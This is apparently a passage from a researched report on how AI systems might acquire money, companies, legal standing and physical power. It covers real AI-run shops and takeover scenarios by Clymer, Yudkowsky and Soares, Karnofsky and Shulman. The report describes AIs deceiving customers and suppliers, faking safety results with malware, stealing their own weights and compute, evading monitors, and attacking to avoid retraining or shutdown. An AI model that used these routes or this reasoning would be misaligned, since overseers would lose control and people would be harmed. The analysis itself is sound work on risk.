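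A buyer with money can't always get chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus by late November. Sellers with unsold servers probably ask new customers fewer questions.

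### AIs that have run real shops

The businesses that AIs have run are tiny. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could also pay people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, by the hour to restock the shop. Andon Labs also posed as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

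Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days.

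Claudius also made false claims. For a while it asked customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee it had invented, promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and later explained this by citing a meeting that never happened. None of it made Claudius any money, so it looks more like confusion than a scheme. However, Anthropic warns that more capable AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

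In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added machines in New York, London and another San Francisco location, and found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Nobody can tell which change helped, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, because the company changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together. The Decoder reports that legal problems and manipulation by humans remained. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that another AI-run machine, in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, was also easy to manipulate. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes a marketplace that Anthropic has since added to its trials.

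Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In the benchmark's second version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into more than $5,000 over a simulated 350 days, according to Rude Vulture. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers, and fixed prices with competing agents. This is much better evidence of profitable dishonesty than anything Claudius did. But the customers were simulated and the instructions practically encouraged dishonesty, so it is unclear how the model would treat real customers.

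In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. It gave an AI agent called Luna a three-year lease, $100,000 and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also deals with suppliers and sets prices, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves. In Leib's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), one of the founders says they want to see how models behave in situations they expect to become common.

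Luna was slow to tell job applicants that it was an AI and made staffing mistakes on the opening weekend, according to AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000*. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) covers its choice of stock. In its first weeks the shop sold only about $2,000 of goods, while Luna spent about $13,000, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, whose AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) adds that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they call the Hall of Shame.

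Andon Market is run by an AI, Luna, but has human owners. Its website calls the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its "Owner", but Andon Labs formally employs the staff and supplied the money. Luna never had to raise capital or persuade a bank to open an account, which a fugitive AI would find much harder than ordering stock. Luna did manage to hire people, who took the jobs even though an AI was choosing the staff.

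The losses are weak evidence about what AI can earn now, because most of these trials used models that are now outdated, and shopkeeping may be a poor business for an AI. An AI would probably earn more from software or research, where it doesn't have to manage physical stock.

### How agents pay and get paid

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a company's credit card, as Luna does. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard also announced systems that let agents pay by card within limits the customer sets. Google published a protocol in which the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy. To receive money, an agent can use its owner's checkout system or payment account. All these methods tie each transaction to a person or company that a bank has identified.

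An AI could hold and spend cryptocurrency without a bank account of its own, because whoever knows the secret key can spend the money, and software can store a key. In 2025 the American exchange Coinbase released a system that lets programs pay each other for web services in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth a dollar each. The AI would still need a person or a company to pay a seller who accepts only ordinary money, such as a landlord.

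### Frozen accounts and loyal customers

A bank balance is only the bank's promise to pay. A company keeps its warehouse because courts and police will remove anyone who tries to take it. If a government decides that a company belongs to a dangerous AI, it can freeze the accounts, cancel the contracts and put somebody else in charge. If the company rents its chips, their owner can switch them off. The largest stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at any address and have done so for the police. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, but exchanges can refuse to convert it.

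Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Russia kept fighting because it had an army, its own factories, and a population that still accepted roubles. An AI whose power consisted only of companies would have no similar resources if governments froze its assets.

A freeze works only if someone suspects the AI and can find its accounts. The Omegas hide their ownership behind chains of companies and good lawyers, and an AI might do the same. But one leak can expose many such chains at once, as in 2016, when documents from a single law firm in Panama exposed more than 200,000 offshore companies. The AI could also spend its money early on things that a freeze doesn't undo. A government can recover a bank balance more easily than it can find every copy of a model or reverse an election that the money helped to win.

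The best reply to the objection is that governments may not want to act against a company that many people profit from. Shareholders would lose their savings and workers their jobs, and politicians would have to explain why. In Tegmark's story, a large part of the world's population ends up more loyal to the Omegas' charity than to its own governments. Tegmark thinks this is cheap because the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 percent of global income before Prometheus. But doubling the incomes of half of humanity at that share of today's world output would cost over $4 trillion a year, more than the combined profits of the world's 500 largest companies. An AI would need to control a big part of the world economy first. It could win over one city or a few legislators for far less.

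TikTok had about 170 million American users when Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year. A popular company can apparently keep operating for a while even after losing in both Congress and the courts. A similar delay could be enough for a misaligned AI that needed only another year to secure its position.

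But TikTok's users were defending the app, and few of them cared who owned it. The dispute ended in January 2026 with a new, mostly American-owned company running TikTok in the United States, and people kept using it. Shareholders and workers at an AI-run firm might likewise fight an order to close the firm but accept an order to replace the AI. They would have much more reason to defend the AI if no other manager, human or artificial, could keep the business profitable.

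## Legal standing for AI systems

An AI that runs a company for human shareholders keeps its job only as long as they want it to. It would be more secure if it had legal standing, which broadly means the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. No country appears to have given an AI this capacity. Companies have had it for centuries, so lawyers who ask how an AI might get it usually start with company law.

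### What an AI can do now

American law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. If a shop's AI orders 500 candles, the shop is bound by the order, even if no human knew about it. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in a 2024 case about an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

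The main American statute on electronic contracts dates from 1999, when automation was much simpler. Scholz (2018) points out that a court could read it as validating every contract made with an algorithm, simply because the contract is electronic. Scholz thinks ordinary contract law gives only weak grounds for enforcing some of these contracts, and warns that the broad reading could allow fraud and market manipulation.

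An AI can't be a legal agent in the way an estate agent can. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that agents and the principals they act for must both be persons. A candle shop's AI therefore can't own the candles or sue a supplier who fails to deliver them, but the shop can do both. An AI needs a legal person, which can be a company, to own property and bring lawsuits for it.

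### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows a company with no people in it. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, noted that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank, and proposed giving such software a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. The method has four steps:

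1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, its computers and some money to the company.
4. The person leaves, and the company carries on with no members.

The software still owns nothing, but it decides what happens to property the company owns, such as a house. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) calls this legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

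The last step is the doubtful one. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. But the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a court could decide that the agreement lapses when the last member leaves. No court seems to have ruled on this. The founder might also try having two such companies own each other, so that each always has a member.

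Other lawyers doubt that judges would accept the result, whatever the statutes say. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) rejects three of their reasons: that the result lies too far outside legal experience, that courts will fear a robot takeover, and that law exists to promote human rights. Even if he is right about the courts, a state legislature could prevent this by requiring every LLC to have a human member. The idea may also work less well abroad. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* considers it under Swiss law, which requires a company to have a representative who lives in Switzerland.

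In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, used the term for legal entities with no human controllers and thought they would be dangerous. LoPucki expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The company gives the algorithm an identity, so it can trade and build up wealth without anyone knowing it is an algorithm.

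LoPucki argues that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, not only American LLCs, and that a company can move quickly to a place with friendlier rules. LoPucki also argues that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which have no human controller, and that no government can effectively ban algorithmic control on its own because governments compete for registrations.

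Later events support the point about governments not knowing who controls a company. A 2021 law would have made most American companies report this, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. The claim that regulation is nearly impossible looks too strong, because governments can act through banks, which generally have to identify the people behind a company. A company with no people might have to rely on cryptocurrency or find a human willing to pose as its owner.

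### Bills and laws up to late 2026

At least nine American states had laws or bills denying AI legal personhood by June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The table lists the main ones and adds a Kentucky proposal described in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

| State | Stage | What it does or would do |
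|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Excludes AI from the definition of a person |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Denies personhood to AI, land, weather and plants, among other things |
| Tennessee | Passed both houses in April 2026 | Excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 | Denies AI personhood |
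| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood |
| Missouri | Introduced for the 2026 session | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood or marriage |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | Confirms that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability |

The official texts of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* confirm the descriptions of those two bills. Sources conflict on Tennessee's bill, which AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists as signed but the Regulatory Review still counted as pending in June.

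*Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the Idaho and Utah laws also exclude other entities from legal personhood, including nonhuman animals and atmospheric gases. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws permanently close the question of AI personhood while research on AI minds continues. A legislature can repeal them, however.

A company run by an AI keeps its legal personhood even if the law denies personhood to the AI. Ohio's bill would also bar AI from serving as a company's director or manager, but a human director who signed whatever an AI recommended would probably comply with the bill.

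Some places have changed company law to give software a larger role. Since 2021, Wyoming has let people form an LLC managed by a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The company must be able to update the program, and it dissolves if it does nothing for a year.

Argentina has come closest to allowing companies without humans. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that included a "non-human corporation". *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as an entity run by AI agents or robots that could sign contracts and hold assets, with human shareholders optional. Even its most autonomous form would need a human representative and a human promoter, who would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation until the company registered.

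Critics still thought the bill went too far. Experts quoted in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) called it a leap into the void. The government retreated in August. *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that a natural or legal person would have to take responsibility for an automated company. That rules out a company with no accountable party, but a "legal person" can be another company, which an AI might also run. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) reports that the bill was still before Congress on 2 October. A separate bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados), also covers automated companies and includes human responsibility in its title.

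Making somebody responsible helps only if they can pay for the harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who argues that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business into many small ones. For example, if the owner of a company with $10 million divides it into 100 companies with $100,000 each, and one of them does $10 million of damage, the victims get 1 percent of what they lost.

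Zucca also points out that many entities would run on the same model, so one defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Misalignment in that model could likewise affect them all. A thousand companies run by copies of one misaligned AI might look like competitors while sharing a goal, and a government would have to find each of them.

### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that some legal rights for AI would make people safer. They do not base their case on the welfare of AIs.

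Salib and Goldstein use a prisoner's dilemma to model the conflict between people and AIs that can plan and have goals people don't share. Such an AI has reason to fear people, who might switch it off or retrain it, and people have reason to fear the AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In the illustration below, the first number in each cell is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets.

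| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans keep the peace, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 if it doesn't. The AI therefore attacks in either case, and so do humans.

A promise not to harm AIs would do little to change this, according to Salib and Goldstein. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains that the promise requires humans to give something up and that they could break it as soon as they felt threatened. A small shift in the balance of power could then restart the conflict.

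Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring certain claims for damages. An AI could work for a week, get paid and decide whether to work another. Neither side risks much in any one deal, and both lose all future deals if they fight. Suppose trade raises each side's payoff for peace from 3 to 5. The AI then does better by keeping the peace if it expects humans to do the same.

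If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Rights can make peace possible in this game, but each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

One objection is that an AI could use the same rights to gather money, computers and loyal employees until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein can reply that trade also makes people richer and gives the AI more to lose. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they observe that corporations and nation-states already have these rights despite being powerful and not human, and that trade reduces the risk of conflict between them.

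This reply succeeds only if peace remains worth more to the AI than an attack, even as rights raise its chance of winning. If victory is worth 1 and defeat −1, as in the earlier example about waiting, an attack with a chance p of success is worth 2p − 1. Suppose an AI without rights values peace at 0.5 and has a 70 percent chance of winning. An attack is worth 0.4, so the AI keeps the peace. Rights then raise the value of peace to 0.85, but the wealth they bring raises the chance of winning to 95 percent. An attack is now worth 0.9, so the AI attacks. If its chance of winning had risen only to 90 percent, an attack would have been worth 0.8, and the AI would have kept the peace.

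The comparison with corporations is only partly reassuring, because a corporation needs human workers and customers and a government can dissolve it, which may not be true of an AI. States are a closer match, but heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent them from going to war in 1914. In Mohseni's model, described above, people have less to offer an AI as it learns to do without them. Rights would therefore help most to keep the peace while the AI still needed people, but during that time it might have put off a takeover even without rights.

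The right to sue could also make an AI harder to correct. If deleting or retraining a model counted as an injury, a developer with good reason to suspect misalignment might have to persuade a judge before doing either. A legislature could exclude such claims, but then the AI would still face the threat of deletion, which is one of the reasons for conflict.

It is also unclear who would hold the rights when one model runs as a million copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and sue, which would give the law a stable unit to deal with. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood altogether, partly because today's most advanced systems work like swarms. They call for natural persons to stay in control, and for AI systems to be registered and to make decisions that people can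 read.

### What standing adds to a takeover

Legal standing protects property as long as courts work and officials obey them. A government that wants to take someone's data centre normally has to give reasons, and the owner can challenge them. Anthropic used this protection in 2026, when a judge ruled one of the government's designations unlawful. An AI that could bring such a case itself might gain months, although judges can freeze assets within hours in an emergency.

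Courts rely on others to enforce their judgments, so an AI's legal title to a data centre won't stop soldiers if the government sends them there in defiance of the courts. The title is also unnecessary for an AI that has already defeated the government.

Legal standing would add little to what an AI can do if it already controls a firm through three willing human directors, because the firm can own factories, hire staff and sue. Standing would mainly free the AI from its directors, who can resign, talk to the police or steal from it. If each director has a 3 percent chance a year of leaving or talking, and departing directors are replaced, the chance that none leaves or talks is about 91 percent over one year but only about 40 percent over ten. Standing is therefore worth more to an AI with a long plan than to one that expects to take power within a year.

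Even a patient AI might do better without legal standing. Applying for rights would draw attention to what the AI owned, while holding those assets through a company with three ordinary directors would not. In AI 2027, humans can no longer stop Agent-5 even though OpenBrain still owns the computers it runs on.

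## Stories in which the AI attacks before it is given factories or armies

An AI has less reason to wait than Agent-5 does in AI 2027 if it expects a rival to overtake it or its developer to replace it. Several writers describe AIs that attack while people still run almost everything. These AIs also need computers, workers and machines, but have to get them without anyone knowingly giving them control of an economy or an army.

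### U3 decides not to wait

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) follows an AI called U3, built by the fictional company OpenEye. Clymer works on AI safety and calls the story a nightmare, not a prediction.

By March 2026, U3 writes almost all of OpenEye's code and manages its security. It plants malware throughout the company's data centres, which lets it control the results that safety researchers see. It then lets a spy take a compressed copy of it, and within months U3 is running in Israel, China and Russia and has reached the open internet. The copies outside OpenEye earn money from remote jobs, trading and scams, and acquire computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips, priced above at about $260 million a year. The smartest versions of U3 stay on OpenEye's machines and send orders to the others.

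U3 could wait for governments to put it in their armies and for chief executives to let it run their companies. It decides that bureaucracies are too slow, because rival AIs are getting stronger every day and some of them are loyal to people. One rival has already accused U3 of being misaligned, but officials assumed that the rival's developer was trying to slow down OpenEye, U3's developer. U3 has hardly any physical machinery, so it plans to destroy most of what people have and then rebuild faster than they can.

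It sets up biotechnology companies with real boards and employees. Laboratory staff follow its instructions through earbuds and believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, while U3 is actually developing biological weapons. It also plants false evidence that China is about to invade Taiwan and that the United States is about to attack China. A forged order to an American warship starts a war, and within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 then releases its weapons. (Clymer's dates slip here, with the war starting in July 2026 and the pandemic, two weeks later, in June.)

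Meanwhile, U3 has prepared hidden bases on every major continent. It has protected members of criminal groups and cults from the disease, and they come to work in the bases under constant surveillance. Russia surrenders in return for vaccines and crops. America and China bomb the bases they can find, but many of these are decoys. By January 2027, only 3 percent of humanity is alive. Robots outnumber human workers by 2031. U3 keeps the survivors in glass domes because it has a little morality left.

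The story takes a good deal of infrastructure for granted:

- OpenEye's data centres, which the company powers and repairs without knowing who controls them
- suppliers, banks and landlords willing to deal with U3's companies
- bases stocked with excavators, concrete mixers, batteries, AI chips, factory machines and weapons, under canopies that hide them from satellites
- recruits who can set up production lines, beginning with simple things such as radios, cameras and protective suits

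U3 also benefits from people's trust in a different AI, an assistant called Nova that OpenEye sells. Nova has spread through the economy so quickly that nobody finds it odd for workers to take orders from software through an earpiece. So U3 manages without an army of its own, but it still relies on integration inside its developer and in the wider economy.

### Whether U3 could rebuild

A reader's comment below the story objects that the surviving 3 percent of humanity could not maintain all the industry U3 needs. That would be about 250 million people, well above the tens of millions who Cotra guesses sustain today's AI. But the survivors are hungry and scattered, and few have the right skills, since only about three of every 100 people who knew how to service a particular machine would be left.

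U3's chips might last, since more than two-fifths would still work after five years if they fail at random after six years on average. Robots are a bigger problem. Clymer has people outnumbering robots by a million to one in August 2026, which implies about 8,000 robots, fewer than manufacturers actually shipped in the first half of that year. If U3 salvaged 50,000 humanoids and 100 million survivors were working, the robots would have to double 11 times in four years, or about every four and a half months, to outnumber the workers by the start of 2031. With only five million workers, the robots would still have to double about every seven months. Davidson and Hadshar estimated a doubling time of around a year, assuming intact mines, power stations and suppliers.

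Clymer anticipates this kind of complaint and asks readers to remember the difference between a blogger and a superintelligence. This is reasonable, since U3 might well find a method that Clymer can't. But a writer could excuse any gap in any story this way, and Clymer is uneasy about relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps". The early part of the story, in which U3 takes over its developer's computers, depends on this excuse much less than the industrial recovery does.

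### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI called Sable also begins inside its developer, a fictional company named Galvanic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes the book as saying that Sable thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. It does this while it is supposed to be solving mathematics problems. Galvanic pays for the computing power. Renting that many H100s for 16 hours would cost about $9.4 million at the late-November price.

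*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) outlines a scenario in which an AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a plague that lasts for years. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, it targets AI researchers first. Sable later improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

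Sable gets some of its resources from people who think they are using a product. It breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with ones Sable has chosen. Whoever runs Sable-mini would then pay for its chips and electricity, so Sable would need less money of its own. For expert labour, Sable makes specialised versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, and damages them so that they follow orders. These versions cannot do physical work, so Sable still needs laboratories that people have built and equipped. It would presumably also need people to keep the electricity on until the microscopic factories could replace them. The story therefore relies on a technology that nobody has yet built to solve the problem of upkeep. The book's website calls the ending the authors' best guess at what is physically possible, but Lee's doubts about how soon anyone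 could build such machines apply here too.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this path because it was plausible and easy to write. They set the story close to the present so they wouldn't have to invent many changes in the world first. They say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and mention an alternative in which AI gradually spreads through the economy until it could push people aside. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they deliberately made Sable's expansion slow and easy to follow. They say they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself and skipped straight to superintelligence.

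Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that the story depends on AI improving very suddenly, which the book barely defends, and that the book treats the amount of computing hardware as largely irrelevant. The story seems to contradict this view of hardware, because Sable performs better on more machines. A stolen copy on a few hundred chips would therefore be much less capable than the original, and could make up the difference only through the rapid self-improvement that Collier doubts. The video version avoids part of this problem by making Sable many separate copies, more like present-day models.

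Kraus also thinks the people in the story are unrealistically careless. Galvanic does no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt the model just as uncritically. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but hides this to avoid attention. In reality, AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. OpenAI's pauses and outside testing that year support Kraus's view, but its failure to act on the warnings before the Hugging Face attack does not. A company that does some testing but misses the important warning would be more realistic than Galvanic, though it might not be much safer.

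### Karnofsky in 2022

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes is an argument with some sketches of how events might go, not a single story. He wanted to show that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He supposed that a company would train a human-level AI in about 2036 using 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run a copy for

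10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or roughly 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year each, which is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could also earn money to pay for more.

Karnofsky's figure for the number of AI workers one company could run was a rough illustration of a future world, and computing power in 2026 falls well short of it. One estimate is that all the world's AI chips could support 6.8 million AI workers, about 2 percent of his figure. The argument also assumes that the AIs cooperate against people. Kraus replies that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

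Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build robots or weapons without fear of shutdown. People they had bribed, tricked or threatened might legally own it. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately create few human-level AIs. This might be even more dangerous, because an escaped AI would have a lot of computing power available and little competition for it. The AI could hack into a few servers and recruit a few people to rent more servers. Rentable chips were scarce in early 2026 but plentiful by late November, so this worry applied for only part of the year.

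### Shulman in 2023

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, asked the researcher Carl Shulman how misaligned AIs could take over. Shulman described a late attack in which people build a huge robot industry and a largely automated army without realising that hostile AIs control them, and one day the army ignores its orders. He said AIs might attack earlier if they feared being discovered or replaced by a newer generation.

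Either way, Shulman expects the crucial step to be a cyberattack on the computers the AIs already run on. The software that trains and monitors an AI also runs on computers, and an AI that controlled them could send its developers reassuring reports while it prepared for a takeover, without needing to escape. Shulman adds that people can easily find the largest data centres, so an AI may be safer staying there and appearing obedient than being openly hostile.

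The AIs would then have to turn control of computers into hard power. Shulman suggests that they could steal cryptocurrency and hire people, including criminals. He also thinks they could threaten individual leaders, and threaten to use biological weapons to deter governments from bombing their data centres. They could offer technology to countries that had fallen behind in exchange for land and workers. By improving their allies' weapons and intelligence, they could reduce the number of allies they needed. With the help of allied countries, they would build robots and factories until they could do without people.

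Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover, early or late, at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He did not put it higher partly because conspiring AIs, unlike human rebels, would be undergoing training. Developers reward whatever looks best to them, so the AIs would have to keep producing good work, including good plans for stopping an AI rebellion.

### Secrecy

An AI that people haven't trusted with factories or weapons can try to acquire its own in secret, but construction is harder to hide than software. U3 can hide a message between two servers without anyone outside the company noticing. A base on every continent needs deliveries, electricity, roads and workers. Even if a canopy hides an excavator from satellites, the driver who delivered it knows where it is.

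An AI could also be caught while preparing in software. Kraus proposes having cheap AI models continually review a more capable AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. This would make a long plot harder to hide, unless the AI had compromised the monitors too, as U3 does. The main objection to plots that rely on secrecy is that the AI has to stay hidden until it can survive discovery, and most of the physical work has to happen before then.

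### Stolen computing power

U3, Sable and Shulman's AIs all steal computing power from the company that built them. This saves them a great deal of money and avoids a suspiciously large order for chips. But the company must keep paying for electricity and replacing broken parts, so the AI has to keep it satisfied. If the company discovers the theft, it can turn off the power. However, U3 estimates that people would need nearly six months to remove its malware, and OpenEye, the company that built it, would hesitate to lose that much time with competitors so close.

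The AI could move to smaller groups of chips scattered around the world. Shulman told Patel that it might fit many of its abilities into smaller models, but he still considered the dependence on large data centres a weakness in the early stages. Lifland's objection that an escaped AI would fall behind also applies here. U3 avoids falling behind by keeping its best versions at OpenEye. Stealing computing power works best while the company still trusts the AI, so it is a poor substitute for that trust.

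### Hired, deceived and threatened people

People can do physical work for an AI, and some already work for Luna, the AI shop manager. Hiring people for a takeover is harder. When Patel raised the difficulty of opening bank accounts, Shulman said that even stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for "a nation-scale military", and that he saw theft as a way to fund smaller, quieter actions.

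A government could give the AIs far more than a few hundred employees could. Shulman compared the AIs to the Spanish conquistadors, who were heavily outnumbered but overthrew the Aztec empire because local peoples joined them and made up most of their army. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to help an AI build robots. Shulman replied that each country might fear that if it refused, another would accept.

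The comparison shows that a small force can win by exploiting other people's quarrels. It is less clear that an AI could do this openly, because any government dealing with a rogue AI would have heard many warnings, while the Aztecs' enemies had not heard about earlier Spanish conquests. The AI might do better to pose as a human company, as U3 does. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a writer with a background in social science and national security, objects more broadly that plans relying on people can fail because people are hard to predict and control, and that an AI might be able to kill everyone without being smart enough to foresee what they will do. U3 needs laboratory workers, spies, naval officers, cult leaders and heads of state to behave roughly as it expects.

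### Weakening humanity

An AI can also gain relative power by destroying what people have. Suppose people have 1,000 factories and an AI has one. If the AI's factories double every year and people build no more, the AI needs about ten years to catch up. If an attack destroys 99 percent of the human factories, ten remain, and the AI can match them in a little over three years if its factories keep doubling at the same rate.

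The chief objection to weakening humanity is that the attack also destroys the AI's own suppliers and kills people it may need. If the AI's doubling time rises from one year to three, it again needs about ten years, so the attack saves no time. The attack may still protect it from interference during those years, because the survivors have fewer weapons and are less able to organise. U3's war and pandemic make sense mainly for this reason.

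Shulman's answer is what he calls a seed, equipment that could rebuild industry from a remote site. It would only need to make parts faster than they wore out, not match today's specialised supply chains. He told Patel that the seed would have to be very large unless technology were much better than it is now. An AI with a seed might fear nuclear war much less than people do, since it may not care if most of its copies are destroyed.

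A threat that the AI never carries out would leave workers and factories intact, and could give governments a reason to let the AI go on building. Shulman imagines an AI offering to treat people well if they leave it alone, when they have no way to check whether the offer is sincere. But by making a threat, the AI would reveal that it is hostile while it still depends on people. Patel asked whether governments would rather accept enormous losses than surrender permanently to an AI. Some might, and an AI that misjudged even one nuclear-armed government could lose its data centres.

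An AI might make that gamble anyway if it expected its developer to retrain it. The semi-outsider review regards this as fairly good news, because an AI forced to strike early would probably have poor odds. It would be good news only if the attempt did limited damage and people responded with more than shallow fixes. A failed attack with biological weapons could still kill millions.

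## Stories in which handing over the economy is itself the loss of control

U3 and Sable plot against people from early on, and somebody could in principle expose them, but in other stories there is no plot for most of the story. People openly hand work to AI, usually for good reasons, and eventually find that they can no longer steer what happens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of such theories, from an AI that cooperates and then suddenly seizes power to AIs that gradually replace people in every economic, political and social role. Chin and colleagues describe gradual loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

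### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described an influential scenario of gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts from the difference between goals that people can quickly measure and goals they can't. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it gets feedback on which messages work. Trial and error can't teach it to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer.

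As AI takes over more decisions, institutions get better at whatever people measure. Companies raise their profits and police forces reduce complaints, but eventually the companies do it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police by suppressing complaints. People correct such problems for a while, but the corrections become too complicated for humans to work out, so people hand that job to AI too and again judge it by some measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

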